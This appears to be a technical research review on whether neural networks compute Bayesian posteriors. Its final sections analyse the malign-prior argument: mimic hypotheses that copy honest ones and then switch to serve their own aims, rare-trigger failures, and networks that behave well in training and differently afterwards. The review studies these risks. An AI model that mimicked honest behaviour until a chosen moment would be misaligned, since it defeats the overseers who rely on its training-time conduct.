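In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Alexandru-Iulius Jerpelea hid a variable in text generated by Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, so that the posterior could be computed. The variable has eight states arranged in a ring. At each token it stays in its state with probability 0.95 and otherwise moves to a neighbouring state, so it remains in a state for about 20 tokens on average. Each state has its own direction in Gemma's activations, and Jerpelea pushed the activations along the current state's direction as the model generated text. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

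The text looks natural, but each state slightly changes the probabilities of the next token. An ideal observer who knows the ring and Gemma's next-token probabilities under each state can track the state with the forward algorithm. To keep this calculation exact, Jerpelea made sure that earlier steering could affect later tokens only through the visible text.

Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters from scratch on about 102 million tokens of this realistic text, rather than testing an existing pretrained model. A ridge regression that predicted the ideal observer's beliefs from the best layer's activations explained 49% of their variation on new documents. The most probable state in the decoded beliefs was the true one 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing.

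One control network was trained on unsteered text, and a linear map recovered little of the belief from it. A second was trained on text with the same eight states and the same probability of staying, but in which the variable could jump to any of the other seven states. Tested on the ring text, this second control still reached 41%, and its most probable state was correct 52% of the time. Most of the fit therefore doesn't depend on knowing the ring, because each state leaves traces in the text that identify it after enough tokens.

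The remaining eight percentage points could reflect knowledge of how the variable moves. To check this, Jerpelea looked only at the *first dwell*, the tokens before the variable first changes state. Knowing the ring hardly helps there, and the difference between the two networks disappeared, as expected if this explanation is right.

The network also learned which states are neighbours. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state using only tokens from the first dwell, before any change of state, because later tokens carry traces of the previous state. The previous state is always a neighbour, so those traces alone would produce a ring. Of the 2,520 possible circular orders, the true one fitted these averages best, although it explained only 38% of their variation. The true order did not fit unusually well in either control.

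Jerpelea did not change the belief inside the network, so we don't know whether the network uses it. Comparing the network's output with a mixture and a product would not help much either, because each token provides only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the state. The eight states therefore make similar predictions, and averaging their probabilities would usually give almost the same result as averaging their log-probabilities.

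### Belief geometry without labels

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for belief representations without specifying the hidden states in advance. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, so Levinson looked for groups of features whose joint activity fills a triangle. The method grouped 16,384 features from layer 20 by the directions they write to, then fitted a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent to each group's activity on web text. Thirteen groups met the geometric criteria. In a small transformer trained on five known hidden processes, the same method found all five and explained, on average, 61% of the variation in beliefs about their states.

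Three features that are each active in a different kind of context can also form a triangle, even if the model doesn't represent a belief that assigns relative probabilities to those contexts. Levinson therefore tested whether position in the triangle predicts the log-probabilities of next tokens better than the best single feature in the group does. Five of the 13 groups passed this test near the corners, in the interior, or both. Three comparison groups of randomly chosen features, which had met the same geometric criteria, failed in both regions.

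This contrast is weak statistical evidence. With five passes among 16 groups, all three random groups would fail about 29% of the time even if passing had nothing to do with whether a group was real. Two of the random groups also had 47 and 51 features, while no real group had more than 26, so their positions had to predict better than the best feature from a larger set. A position in a triangle also consists of two numbers, so it can predict better than one feature just because the group carries two kinds of information, neither of which has to be a probability.

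One of the five groups, whose corners seem to correspond to first-, second- and third-person text, also responded to steering. It scored 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how often the generated text matched the intended corner, while the random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36. But position in this group predicted better than the best single feature only near the corners, and worse in the interior, where a belief would be uncertain. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, and they cover one layer of one model.

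### Shifting a belief with examples and steering

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's output changes as a Bayesian belief would. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether a statement is something it would say, after giving it up to 128 example answers that match a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. They then measured the probability that the model would answer a new question as the persona would.

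They also steered the model directly. They subtracted its average activation on one set of contrasting examples from its average on the other, and added the resulting vector to one layer with strength m. Their formula for the combined effect of steering and N examples is

log-odds of the persona = b + a·m + γ · N^(1−α)

Here b is the prior log-odds, a·m is the shift from steering, and the last term is the evidence from the examples. If the examples are independent given the persona, Bayes' rule requires α = 0, which means each example adds the same amount of evidence on average. A positive α makes later examples count for less. Bigelow and colleagues include this discount because earlier studies of in-context learning found diminishing returns from additional examples.

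Suppose b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the persona becomes as probable as the alternative after 36 examples, because the square root of 36 cancels the −6. Steering with m = 1 reduces this to 16, and m = −1 raises it to 64.

The formula predicted the output at steering strengths not used to fit it, with an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas. It also predicted how many examples were needed for the persona to become more probable than the alternative (correlation 0.97). Results for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B were similar. The formula worked only for moderate steering, because the answers approached 50–50 at large strengths. Steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini-instruct.

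The matching answer was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so steering can't work just by raising the logit of one answer. The model has to internally combine the persona with the content of the statement. This result is more informative than a smooth curve alone, because the curve averages over many prompts and would also be smooth if the model switched abruptly at different points on different prompts.

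The experiment doesn't test how the model averages predictions, because the formula assumes that the persona always gives the matching answer and the alternative never does. Under that assumption, the probability of a matching answer equals the posterior probability of the persona. If the persona gave the matching answer only 95% of the time, a mixture would level off at a probability of 0.95 (log-odds of 2.94), while the log-odds predicted by the formula would keep rising. Repeating the experiment with less consistent personas could test for this, as in the experiments on hidden common causes.

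Yan and colleagues used the same persona data to study activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each prompt listed statements by one of three personas, followed by a cue for another. They computed a task vector for each persona from separate statements, then expressed the layer 6 activation at the cue as a weighted combination of the three vectors. As the number of statements rose from 0 to 128, the weight on the correct persona rose from 1/3 to 0.95, and the other two weights fell to nearly zero. They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

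This is broadly what a posterior should do, but without the exact posterior we can't tell whether 0.95 is the right weight. If each statement were twice as probable under its own persona as under either of the others, an exact posterior would pass 0.95 after six statements. Yan and colleagues describe the evidence as observational, and they have not yet steered a pretrained model along these persona vectors.

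They also examined 12 simple tasks, such as translating a word into French or giving its antonym, in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. As the number of examples grew, the activations moved towards the task's vector. When they altered the tasks in unnatural ways, the activations stayed almost orthogonal to the space of task vectors. This resembles the separation between familiar and new tasks in their small transformers, although Gemma-3-4B was an exception.

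### Prompts that mix tasks

Xiong and colleagues found that their small transformer roughly followed the proportions of two tasks in its prompt. They also gave mixed prompts to GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B. In one test, the prompt contained addition examples, 20 each with answers in numerals, English, French and Spanish. All three models gave substantial probability to more than one kind of answer, but did not divide it evenly. On one prompt, Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22. In another test, the prompt mixed examples giving a country's capital city, its continent and its name in upper case, and GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the capital city. Among Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones generally followed the proportions more closely.

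Xiong and colleagues also extracted a task vector for each of two tasks from Llama-3 8B and inserted weighted averages of the two vectors into the model. The model then produced both tasks' answers without any examples in the prompt. However, this reproduced the effect of mixed prompts only in part. The model gave more probability to irrelevant answers than it did with mixed prompts, and the answers' probabilities followed the weights less closely.

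A model's output proportions are not necessarily posterior weights, because a Bayesian predictor often should not follow the proportions of examples in the prompt. Suppose the predictor assumes that each prompt comes from a single task, and that an example is 99 times as probable under its own task as under the other. Twelve examples of one task and eight of the other then favour the first by 99⁴ to one, or about 96 million to one, rather than 60 to 40. Following the proportions makes sense if each example can come from either task. With a uniform prior over how often each task occurs, the next example then comes from the first task with probability 13/22, or 0.59.

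Language models have seen lists of both kinds, so we don't know which assumption they should make. The small transformer is a clearer case, because every prompt in its training contained only one task. On mixed prompts, its weights behaved more like proportions than like a posterior over single tasks, but its training had no mixed prompts that could have penalised this.

### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a test that doesn't require knowing the model's hypotheses or prior. It applies to *exchangeable* data, whose joint probability doesn't depend on the order of the observations. For such data, a Bayesian predictor must satisfy the *martingale property*, which means that if it generates further observations from its own predictions and updates on them, its prediction stays the same on average.

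If a coin's bias is unknown and all biases are equally probable at first, the probability of heads after two heads and a tail is 3/5, or 0.6. It rises to 4/6 if the next flip is heads and falls to 3/6 if it is tails, so the average prediction after another flip is still 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. A predictor that also starts at 0.6 but moves to 0.8 after heads and 0.5 after tails would average 0.68. Its probability of heads would rise on average just from generating its own data, which contain no new information.

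Falck and colleagues tested six models, including Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the coin-flip test, they gave each model 50 flips and had it generate more. With 25 generated flips, most results were within the range for a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. With 100, more models drifted. In one test with Gaussian data, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other versions of the test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

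Falck and colleagues also checked how quickly uncertainty about the coin's bias shrinks as more flips are observed. It shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and closer to that rate in Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3 model. They conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian.

Failing this test rules out a mixture of exchangeable hypotheses, but not every Bayesian mixture. For example, a Bayesian predictor that is certain heads and tails alternate must, after heads, predict tails for the next flip and heads for the one after. Its prediction changes even though it has learned nothing. A language model has to infer from the prompt that order doesn't matter, and it has seen many sequences where order does.

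Falck and colleagues partly allow for this. They note that a model might switch from continuing the data to another task, such as acting as a dialogue system, and that a switch becomes more likely as the model generates more. If the chance were 1% at each step, the probability of at least one switch would be 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. They therefore kept the sequences fairly short and removed outliers. They also reply that order-dependence is a fault whenever the user knows the order is irrelevant, as in a clinical trial. Such order-dependence is a good reason not to rely on a model's simulated patients, even if the model is Bayesian under some other set of hypotheses.

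### Coin flips and overconfidence

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, find that language models often start with biased priors but, given enough flips, broadly update as Bayes' rule requires. The remaining deviations come mainly from the priors. Biased priors don't explain the drift that Falck and colleagues found, because the martingale property holds for every prior over a coin's bias. The two studies are compatible if a model responds well to observed flips but becomes less reliable as it generates further flips itself.

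Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) find in *BayesBench* that models respond unreliably even to observed coin flips. They gave seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, up to 100 flips in a conversation. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' estimates often moved too far towards 0 or 100%. Both model families were released in 2024, so the results may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026.

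After 75 heads in 100 flips, the Bayesian probability of heads under a uniform prior is 76/102, or 0.745. Any reasonably broad prior would give almost the same answer, so a biased prior is unlikely to explain a large overshoot. The model might instead compute an accurate probability internally but output logits that are too large. Doubling the log-odds, for example, would change odds of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1 and raise the probability from 0.75 to 0.90. Samanta and colleagues point out that training a pretrained model to be an assistant can make it overconfident, and all seven of their models had been trained this way.

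In another of their tests, the model is given up to 50 ratings from a film viewer who belongs to one of four types. It has to infer the viewer's type, then predict their rating of another film. The Bayesian answer is a mixture of the four types' predictions. The table shows the average total variation distance from the exact distributions, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap.

| Model | Distance for the viewer's type | Distance for the predicted rating |
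|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.614 | 0.281 |
| Llama 8B | 0.619 | 0.397 |
| Llama 70B | 0.454 | 0.530 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.613 | 0.367 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.558 | 0.498 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.514 | 0.565 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.473 | 0.657 |

The largest model in each family inferred the type best, but its rating predictions were furthest from the exact mixture. This may be partly because the prompt gives only each type's average rating for a film, while the exact predictor uses the whole distribution. A model that put nearly all its probability on the average rating would be far from the exact mixture even if it had identified the type correctly. A fairer test of averaging would give the model the full distributions.

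Samanta and colleagues also prompted the models to predict a rating given each type. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities the model gives to the types produces a mixture. This mixture gave much the same results as using only the most probable type. For several models, naming that type in the prompt made the prediction more accurate than prompting for a rating without naming a type. In those cases, the direct prediction was evidently not the mixture implied by the model's other answers. But each answer came from a different prompt, and a model might average consistently within one prompt without being consistent across several.

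The same gap appeared in medical conversations. The strongest models gave a probability of about 0.80 to the correct description of how a patient reports symptoms, such as exaggerating them or playing them down. But when the models weren't told to take this into account, their errors in judging the urgency of the case stayed roughly the same as the conversation went on.

### Training a model to update better

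Models that update poorly can improve with training. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that Qiu and colleagues trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. It has to infer how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price.

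Qiu and colleagues trained one version of Gemma-2 9B on users' true choices and another on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which are sometimes wrong. Before this training, the model agreed with the assistant about as often as expected by chance (one third of the time). After it, the second version agreed with the assistant more often than the first did.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then decoded the models' beliefs about the user's preferences and tested whether the models used them. They changed the beliefs by blending in average activations from examples with strong preferences, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same.

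| Gemma-2 9B | Trained on true choices | Trained on Bayesian recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Bayesian assistant | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Agreement when a formula uses the decoded beliefs | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| KL divergence of the decoded belief before the last round | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Balanced accuracy after changing the belief | 0.52 | 0.77 |

The model trained on Bayesian recommendations had more accurate beliefs and used them better. Replacing its final steps with the exact formula improved agreement by only two percentage points, compared with nine for the other model. The intervention worked best in the middle layers. Later layers still contained a decodable belief, but changing it had little effect, so this is another case where a probe finds information that the model no longer uses.

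Changing the belief required editing 33 token positions across eight layers, and editing a single position in one layer had no effect. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that the model gathers evidence from the whole conversation at once instead of updating one belief after each round. Agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.68 when they restricted attention so that the model could only gather evidence all at once, and to 0.56 when it could only update round by round. This fits the way attention collects evidence in parallel, although both restrictions reduced agreement.

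The experiment shows that better training examples help, but it doesn't rule out that a model could learn to be Bayesian from true choices. With enough data and capacity, cross-entropy training on true choices favours the posterior predictive. The Bayesian recommendations may be less noisy, because nobody can reliably infer a user's choice in early rounds. The two targets also differ. Predicting the user's choice means adding up, for each flight, the probabilities of the preferences under which it would be best, which gives a mixture. The assistant instead recommends the flight with the highest *expected utility*, the average of its value to the user over the possible preferences.

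When Tsvilodub and colleagues compare full probability distributions, they convert these expected utilities into probabilities with a softmax. If each possible set of preferences predicts a choice through the same softmax, the result is exactly the weighted geometric product of those predictions. For example, suppose that two sets of preferences are equally probable, and that the first flight is worth two points more than the second under set A and one point less under set B. The softmax gives the first flight a probability of 0.88 under A and 0.27 under B. A mixture averages these to 0.57, but the softmax of the expected advantage, half a point, is 0.62. A model that matches the softmax target could therefore weight the alternatives by an internal posterior and still combine them by adding logits.

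## What an internal mixture means for arguments about malign hypotheses

In the experiments so far, the hypotheses are dice, hidden states, personas and users' preferences. A well-known argument in AI safety concerns a predictor whose hypotheses are computer programs, some of which contain intelligent agents that could distort its predictions. The argument relies on properties that every mixture has, so a network with an internal mixture would share them. But the mixtures that researchers have looked for in transformers are over tasks within a context, and finding such a mixture tells us little about whether training itself assigns weights to programs.

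### Agents inside programs

Solomonoff induction is an idealised predictor that averages over all the programs that could have generated the data so far. A program of ℓ bits has a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024, *Learning Universal Predictors*). Running time doesn't affect the weight, so a program that takes billions of years to print its next symbol has a higher prior weight than a slightly longer one that prints it immediately.

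The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that agents inside such programs could come to control some of the predictions. Xu (2020) develops the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. A very short program can simulate a universe with simple laws for an enormous time and output the contents of part of it. If intelligent life evolves there, it could work out that someone elsewhere might be using its universe to make predictions. The inhabitants might then simulate worlds where people base important decisions on Solomonoff induction, and arrange for the output of the program simulating them to match the data those people see. The program would keep its weight as long as the match lasted. When an important decision came, the inhabitants could change the prediction to suit their own aims.

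Xu estimates that such a program might need only 16 bytes to specify Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules), a starting pattern and a way of reading out a cell. Xu considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range. By comparison, the data that identify one important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information, so every program that predicts them must be long. The agents can also ignore worlds where they have nothing to gain. If they care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, and one decision in a thousand, concentrating on those could raise their weight there by a factor of 10⁹ to 10¹². This is equivalent to shortening the program by 30 to 40 bits, although the figures are guesses.

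Xu argues that a program can predict honestly and then switch without having to describe the switch, because the switch follows from the agents' own reasoning. Describing it would make the program longer than one that never switches, and an extra 20 bits would reduce the program's weight by a factor of about a million. The agents would still have to guess which part of their universe the program outputs, and they may observe nothing that reveals it. Xu suggests that they could send their predictions through many likely channels at once.

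The LessWrong post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the separate problem that Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so agents inside a program can't run it or exactly simulate anyone who does. They could still reason about computable approximations, which are all that anyone could use in practice. But a predictor that runs many programs for up to T steps each takes far more than T steps in total, so none of those programs could simulate the predictor step by step.

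Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, describes another reason for doubt. If sound reasoning gives weight to the possibility that we live in a simulation whose operators will interfere, we should take it seriously too, and the resulting prediction is not an attack. Wyeth once found this objection persuasive but has partly changed position.

### What a mixture lets one hypothesis do

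Bayes' rule changes the relative weights of two hypotheses only when their predictions differ. A *mimic*, a hypothesis that copies an honest one until some chosen moment, therefore keeps its weight relative to the honest one until then, however long the sequence is. The copy has to be very accurate, because if the mimic's loss is 0.01 nats per token higher than the honest hypothesis's, its relative weight falls by a factor of about 22,000 over 1,000 tokens.

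A hypothesis's current weight also limits its influence. Suppose it has weight w and gives a token probability m, while the other hypotheses together give that token probability h. The mixture's probability is

w · m + (1 − w) · h

This differs from h by w · (m − h), which can never be larger than w in either direction.

The mixture's total loss has a limit as well. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves that for every sequence, and every hypothesis with prior weight w,

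loss of the mixture ≤ loss of the hypothesis + log(1/w)

This holds because the mixture's probability for the whole sequence is a sum that includes w times the hypothesis's probability, so it is at least as large as that term. If an honest hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.01, the mixture's total log loss over the sequence is at most about 4.6 nats higher than that hypothesis's.

This guarantee offers limited protection because it bounds the total excess loss but not when it occurs, so all of it could fall on one crucial prediction. The bound is also larger when the honest hypothesis has a smaller prior weight. If the shortest honest program is a megabyte long, the bound allows about eight million bits of excess loss.

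### A mimic with one per cent of the weight

Suppose an honest hypothesis has weight 0.99 and a mimic has weight 0.01, and they have agreed on every token so far. Now the mimic gives one token a probability of 0.99, while the honest hypothesis gives it 0.001. The table shows what happens next, both with these weights and with the weights swapped.

| | Mimic's weight is 0.01 | Mimic's weight is 0.99 |
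|---|---|---|
| Mixture's probability for the mimic's token | 0.011 | 0.980 |
| Weighted geometric product's probability for it | 0.001 | 0.989 |
| Mimic's weight if that token appears | 0.909 | 0.99999 |
| Mimic's weight if another token appears | 0.0001 | 0.498 |

With a weight of 0.01, the mimic makes its token about 11 times as probable under the mixture, but barely changes the token's probability under the geometric product. If the token doesn't appear, the mimic loses 99% of its weight. With a weight of 0.99, the mimic controls the prediction and still has half the weight after one wrong prediction. A second wrong prediction would reduce its weight to about 1%, but it may already have caused harm by then.

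The mimic can also gain weight when the predictor generates its own data. When a language model writes text, it samples each token from its prediction and adds it to the context. In the first column of the table, the mimic's token would come up about 1.1% of the time, and the mimic's weight would then jump to 91%. In nearly all other cases, its weight would drop to almost zero. Its average weight stays at 1%, as the martingale property requires, but the mimic comes to dominate the mixture in about one text in a hundred.

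If a network multiplied its hypotheses' predictions instead of mixing them, a mimic could do less to promote an unlikely token but more to suppress a likely one. Suppose an honest hypothesis with weight 0.9 gives a token a probability of 0.9, and a mimic with weight 0.1 gives it one in ten billion. The mixture still gives the token 0.81, while the geometric product gives it only 0.42. If the mimic assigned a probability of exactly zero, the product would too, however small the mimic's weight. So even if the network did combine hypotheses as a product, the additive readout would not by itself protect it from a malign hypothesis.

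### Tasks within a context and programs behind the training data

The argument about Solomonoff induction concerns programs that explain everything the predictor has seen. The experiments on transformers concern something narrower. For example, the dice network of Yan and colleagues infers which of three dice produced the rolls in its context. It starts afresh with each sequence, and its parameters stay fixed during inference. Training has already built its hypotheses into those parameters.

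A posterior over programs would instead rank explanations of the whole training set. For example, one program might pick a die at random for every sequence, while a mimic might match it on every training sequence but use different dice afterwards. A Bayesian learner would keep both programs and average their predictions, and no single context would reset their weights. If transformers have a posterior of this kind, it is a property of the learning process, not the forward pass.

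So evidence that a forward pass computes a posterior over dice is not evidence that training computes a posterior over programs. Agarwal and colleagues draw the same distinction about their wind-tunnel experiments. They "do not claim a Bayesian posterior over network weights", only a posterior predictive over latent task variables such as the hidden state, and they exclude general Bayesian model selection. The later experiments by Dalal and colleagues required the model to choose between two classes of mapping, but both classes were in the training data, so this was also inference within a context.

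If training does not average over programs, the weight bounds no longer limit a mimic's influence. In a mixture, a mimic with 1% of the weight can change any probability by at most one percentage point. If training instead settles on a single program, a mimic has either no influence or complete control. Whether a network could behave well throughout training and differently afterwards then depends on which parameters gradient descent finds, and experiments on in-context posteriors don't test this.

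### Is deep learning a form of Solomonoff induction?

There is an argument that training a network resembles Solomonoff induction even though it produces only one network. Suppose all programs are 30 bits long, and some function needs only 10 of those bits. The other 20 can take any value, so one program in 1,024 computes that function. If a function needs 20 bits, only about one program in a million computes it. Picking programs at random would therefore favour simple functions, even without an explicit preference for short programs.

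In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry discuss whether the same holds for neural networks, with parameter settings in place of programs. Lucius suggests that simple functions take up exponentially more of the parameter space than complicated ones, and that fitting a large network to data therefore roughly approximates Solomonoff induction with less compute. He stresses that this account is oversimplified.

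*From SLT to AIT* makes part of this precise by comparing a Bayesian learner that starts with a uniform distribution over a bounded region of parameters with any one good parameter setting. The learner's total loss exceeds the setting's by at most a chosen tolerance per example, plus the logarithm of a volume ratio. The ratio is the volume of the whole region divided by the volume of the part that computes nearly the same function as the setting. If that part takes up 2⁻⁵⁰ of the region, the logarithm is 50 bits. This is Sterkenburg's bound with volume in place of prior weight, and it holds even when new data come from a different distribution.

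The post leaves open whether a uniform prior over parameters resembles a prior over programs. A program can simulate any network to a chosen precision, so a mixture over programs should do about as well as one over networks, given enough computing power. It is less clear that a mixture over networks would do about as well as one over programs. A family of polynomials also has parameters, but nobody would expect it to behave like a collection of programs. The post conjectures that the two priors might be similar for some more capable architectures.

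Even a proof would be about Bayesian learning, whereas gradient descent starts from one set of parameters and improves it in small steps. Kaarel and Dmitry think this difference is decisive. Their example is parity, where the label depends on whether an odd number of inputs in some hidden subset are 1. The rule is short, and simple linear algebra can find the subset, but neural networks struggle to learn it. A partly correct subset predicts no better than a wrong one, so gradient descent has no path of gradual improvement to follow. Dmitry concludes that gradient descent needs such a path from a generic starting point and will usually miss the solution that a Bayesian prior would favour. The network's size and depth also stay fixed during training, so gradient descent never compares programs of different lengths or running times.

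Kaarel does see one similarity between neural networks and Solomonoff induction, which pools the predictions of all programs that still fit the data. Dmitry's work suggests that when a network learns group operations, a type of algebraic problem, training produces many small circuits, each only slightly better than guessing, and the network adds their outputs together.

The comparison with a mixture is limited if the circuits add their outputs as logits. Suppose 100 circuits each contribute 0.05 nats in favour of the same one of two answers. Adding these contributions gives that answer a probability of 0.993, while averaging the circuits' separate probabilities gives 0.512. Adding logits also lacks the protection that a mixture offers, because no posterior weight limits how far a single circuit can move the answer's probability.

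### Testing language models against a mixture bound

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) reject the comparison with Solomonoff induction altogether. They argue that next-token training fits the conditional probabilities in the data, and that nothing in the training objective weights programs by length. More computation improves the fit but doesn't introduce that weighting.

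They also tested 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters on streams of digits from a class of 177,591 programs. They compared the models with the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, a simple rule that predicts each symbol from how often it has appeared. By the loss bound above, a mixture that gives this rule a prior weight of 0.10 can be at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits behind it. After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median was 36.5 and the worst was 128.

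This is a clever way to test for a mixture without looking inside a model, but the result depends on the chosen weight. Language models learn mostly from text, so they could reasonably give a digit-counting rule a weight much less than 0.10. Over 256 symbols, the three best models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, which would fit a mixture that gives the rule a weight of about 1/128 to 1/8,192. The other models kept falling further behind, which is better evidence against a mixture that includes the rule. The models also gave some probability to continuations that no program in the class could produce. The experiment measures predictions within a context, so it can't show whether the learning process weighs up programs.

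Sterkenburg questions whether Solomonoff induction is a useful ideal for machine learning. It is reliable because it gives some weight to every computable possibility, and it isn't clear what its preference for short programs adds. Also, no computable predictor can match this reliability. For any computable predictor, we can build a computable sequence of bits that it never learns, by always choosing a next bit that the predictor gives a probability of at most 0.5. A trained transformer is a computable predictor, so it can approximate Solomonoff induction only on some sequences.

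### Networks trained on random programs

The two kinds of hypothesis are most similar in the experiments of Grau-Moya and colleagues, who trained networks on the output of random programs. Each program was a task, and the network had to predict the program's output one symbol at a time. If training reaches the optimum, the network computes the posterior predictive, which is a mixture over programs, within a forward pass. This is compatible with the argument by Zenil and colleagues that the training objective doesn't weight programs, because here the weighting comes from the training data.

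The programs used a minimal language with seven instructions. Grau-Moya and colleagues ran each program for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and kept at most 256 output symbols. They trained transformers, LSTMs and other networks in three sizes. Larger networks generally predicted better, and all the networks achieved a lower loss than a loose baseline calculated from the length of the actual programs. Transformers trained on this data also did somewhat better than chance on other algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings.

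The researchers had an exact Bayesian answer only for a simpler type of data, in which the next bit depends on a variable number of earlier bits. On that data, the largest transformer matched the Bayes-optimal predictor, which averages over all the possible dependency structures. On sequences four times as long as those in training, the transformers failed, while LSTMs performed better. These results are evidence only about behaviour, because the researchers did not look for posterior weights inside the networks or change them.

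Grau-Moya and colleagues say that they can't guarantee their networks are universal predictors. Approximating one in a straightforward way would take enough width to run many programs side by side and as many layers as the programs have steps, although shortcuts may reduce the number of layers. The networks come close to Solomonoff induction in form, but their hypotheses are far too small to contain the agents in Christiano's argument. The programs are limited to 1,000 steps and 200 memory cells, and nothing resembling a civilisation can evolve within those limits.

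### Close approximations can fail in rare contexts

A trained network is at best close to a mixture, and the guarantee about total loss is much weaker for an approximation. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a predictor whose expected loss over a whole sequence is at most η bits above the mixture's. Its extra squared error, averaged over environments according to the prior, is at most 0.69η. But in an environment with prior weight w, the extra error can reach about η/w.

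Their construction shows how this can happen. It changes a predictor so that, after a context that occurs with a probability of one in a million, the predictor treats the next 10,000 outcomes as fair coin flips. This adds at most 0.01 bits to the expected loss. But in an environment that always produces this context, the predictor will guess blindly 10,000 times in a row. An exact mixture that gave this environment a prior weight of about one in a million would lose only about 20 bits more than a predictor that knew the environment from the start.

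The theorem implies that a harmful response to a rare trigger need not come from any hypothesis with a measurable weight. It could come from the difference between the network and the mixture, and it would hardly affect the training loss. But the theorem describes the worst case and doesn't predict that training will produce such failures. Feder and Urbanke's transformers, for example, closely followed the Bayesian predictor even on shuffled sequences that were extremely improbable under the training distribution.

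### An imitator that uses its weights

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) shows how a predictor could use posterior weights to guard against bad hypotheses. Its imitator learns to act like a human demonstrator and keeps an explicit posterior over models of that person. At each step, the imitator selects every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it. It then gives each possible action the lowest probability that any selected model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

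Under this rule, in the example with the honest hypothesis and the mimic, the imitator doesn't ask for help while the two agree, because their minimum probabilities add up to one. When they diverge, the minimum is 0.001 for the mimic's token and 0.01 for all other tokens combined, so the imitator asks for help with probability 0.989, provided that α is at most 0.01. Asking also provides evidence against the mimic, whose weight falls to 0.0001 if the demonstrator chooses another token.

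In a toy example with about half a million models, the imitator recommended restaurants to three demanding clients who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. No client left in any of 20 runs. The imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or in roughly 4% of the steps that required a recommendation (about three eighths of the total).

The formal guarantees require the true demonstrator to be among the models, and Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true demonstrator's prior weight. If malign models were vastly more probable than the true one, α would have to be tiny, and many more models would have to agree before the imitator could act alone. The method also needs each serious model's weight and separate prediction, but an ordinary transformer outputs only the combined result. In principle, the belief weights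 that Yan and colleagues found could supply some of this information, but only for tasks within the context, not for alternative explanations of the training data.

### What the malign case would need inside a forward pass

A network would first need a hypothesis that agrees with an honest one for a long time and then departs from it. Training could well provide this. Novels and news reports contain swindlers and double agents, so a good language model should give some weight to the possibility that an author only seems trustworthy. That weighting accurately reflects human writing and isn't malign in Christiano's sense, in which agents change the prediction for their own reasons. A deceptive character inside a network would be comparable only if the computation that represents it chose tokens for their effects on the world, rather than because such a character would probably write them.

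This computation would also have to fit into a fixed number of layers, which rules out simulating a universe until agents evolve. Writing out intermediate steps relaxes the limit, and *From SLT to AIT* notes that transformers that do this can simulate a universal machine with bounded time and memory. But some of the intermediate results then appear in the text, where people can inspect them.

The network would have to preserve the malign hypothesis's weight until its predictions diverge from those of the hypothesis it mimics. This is harder if the network stores separate beliefs about parts of what it models instead of complete rival hypotheses. Training can also change the hypothesis itself, whereas programs in Solomonoff induction gain or lose weight but never change. If a mimic's predictions diverge during training and increase the loss, gradient descent can alter those predictions as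 well as the mimic's weight. This correction doesn't apply to a divergence that never happens in training.

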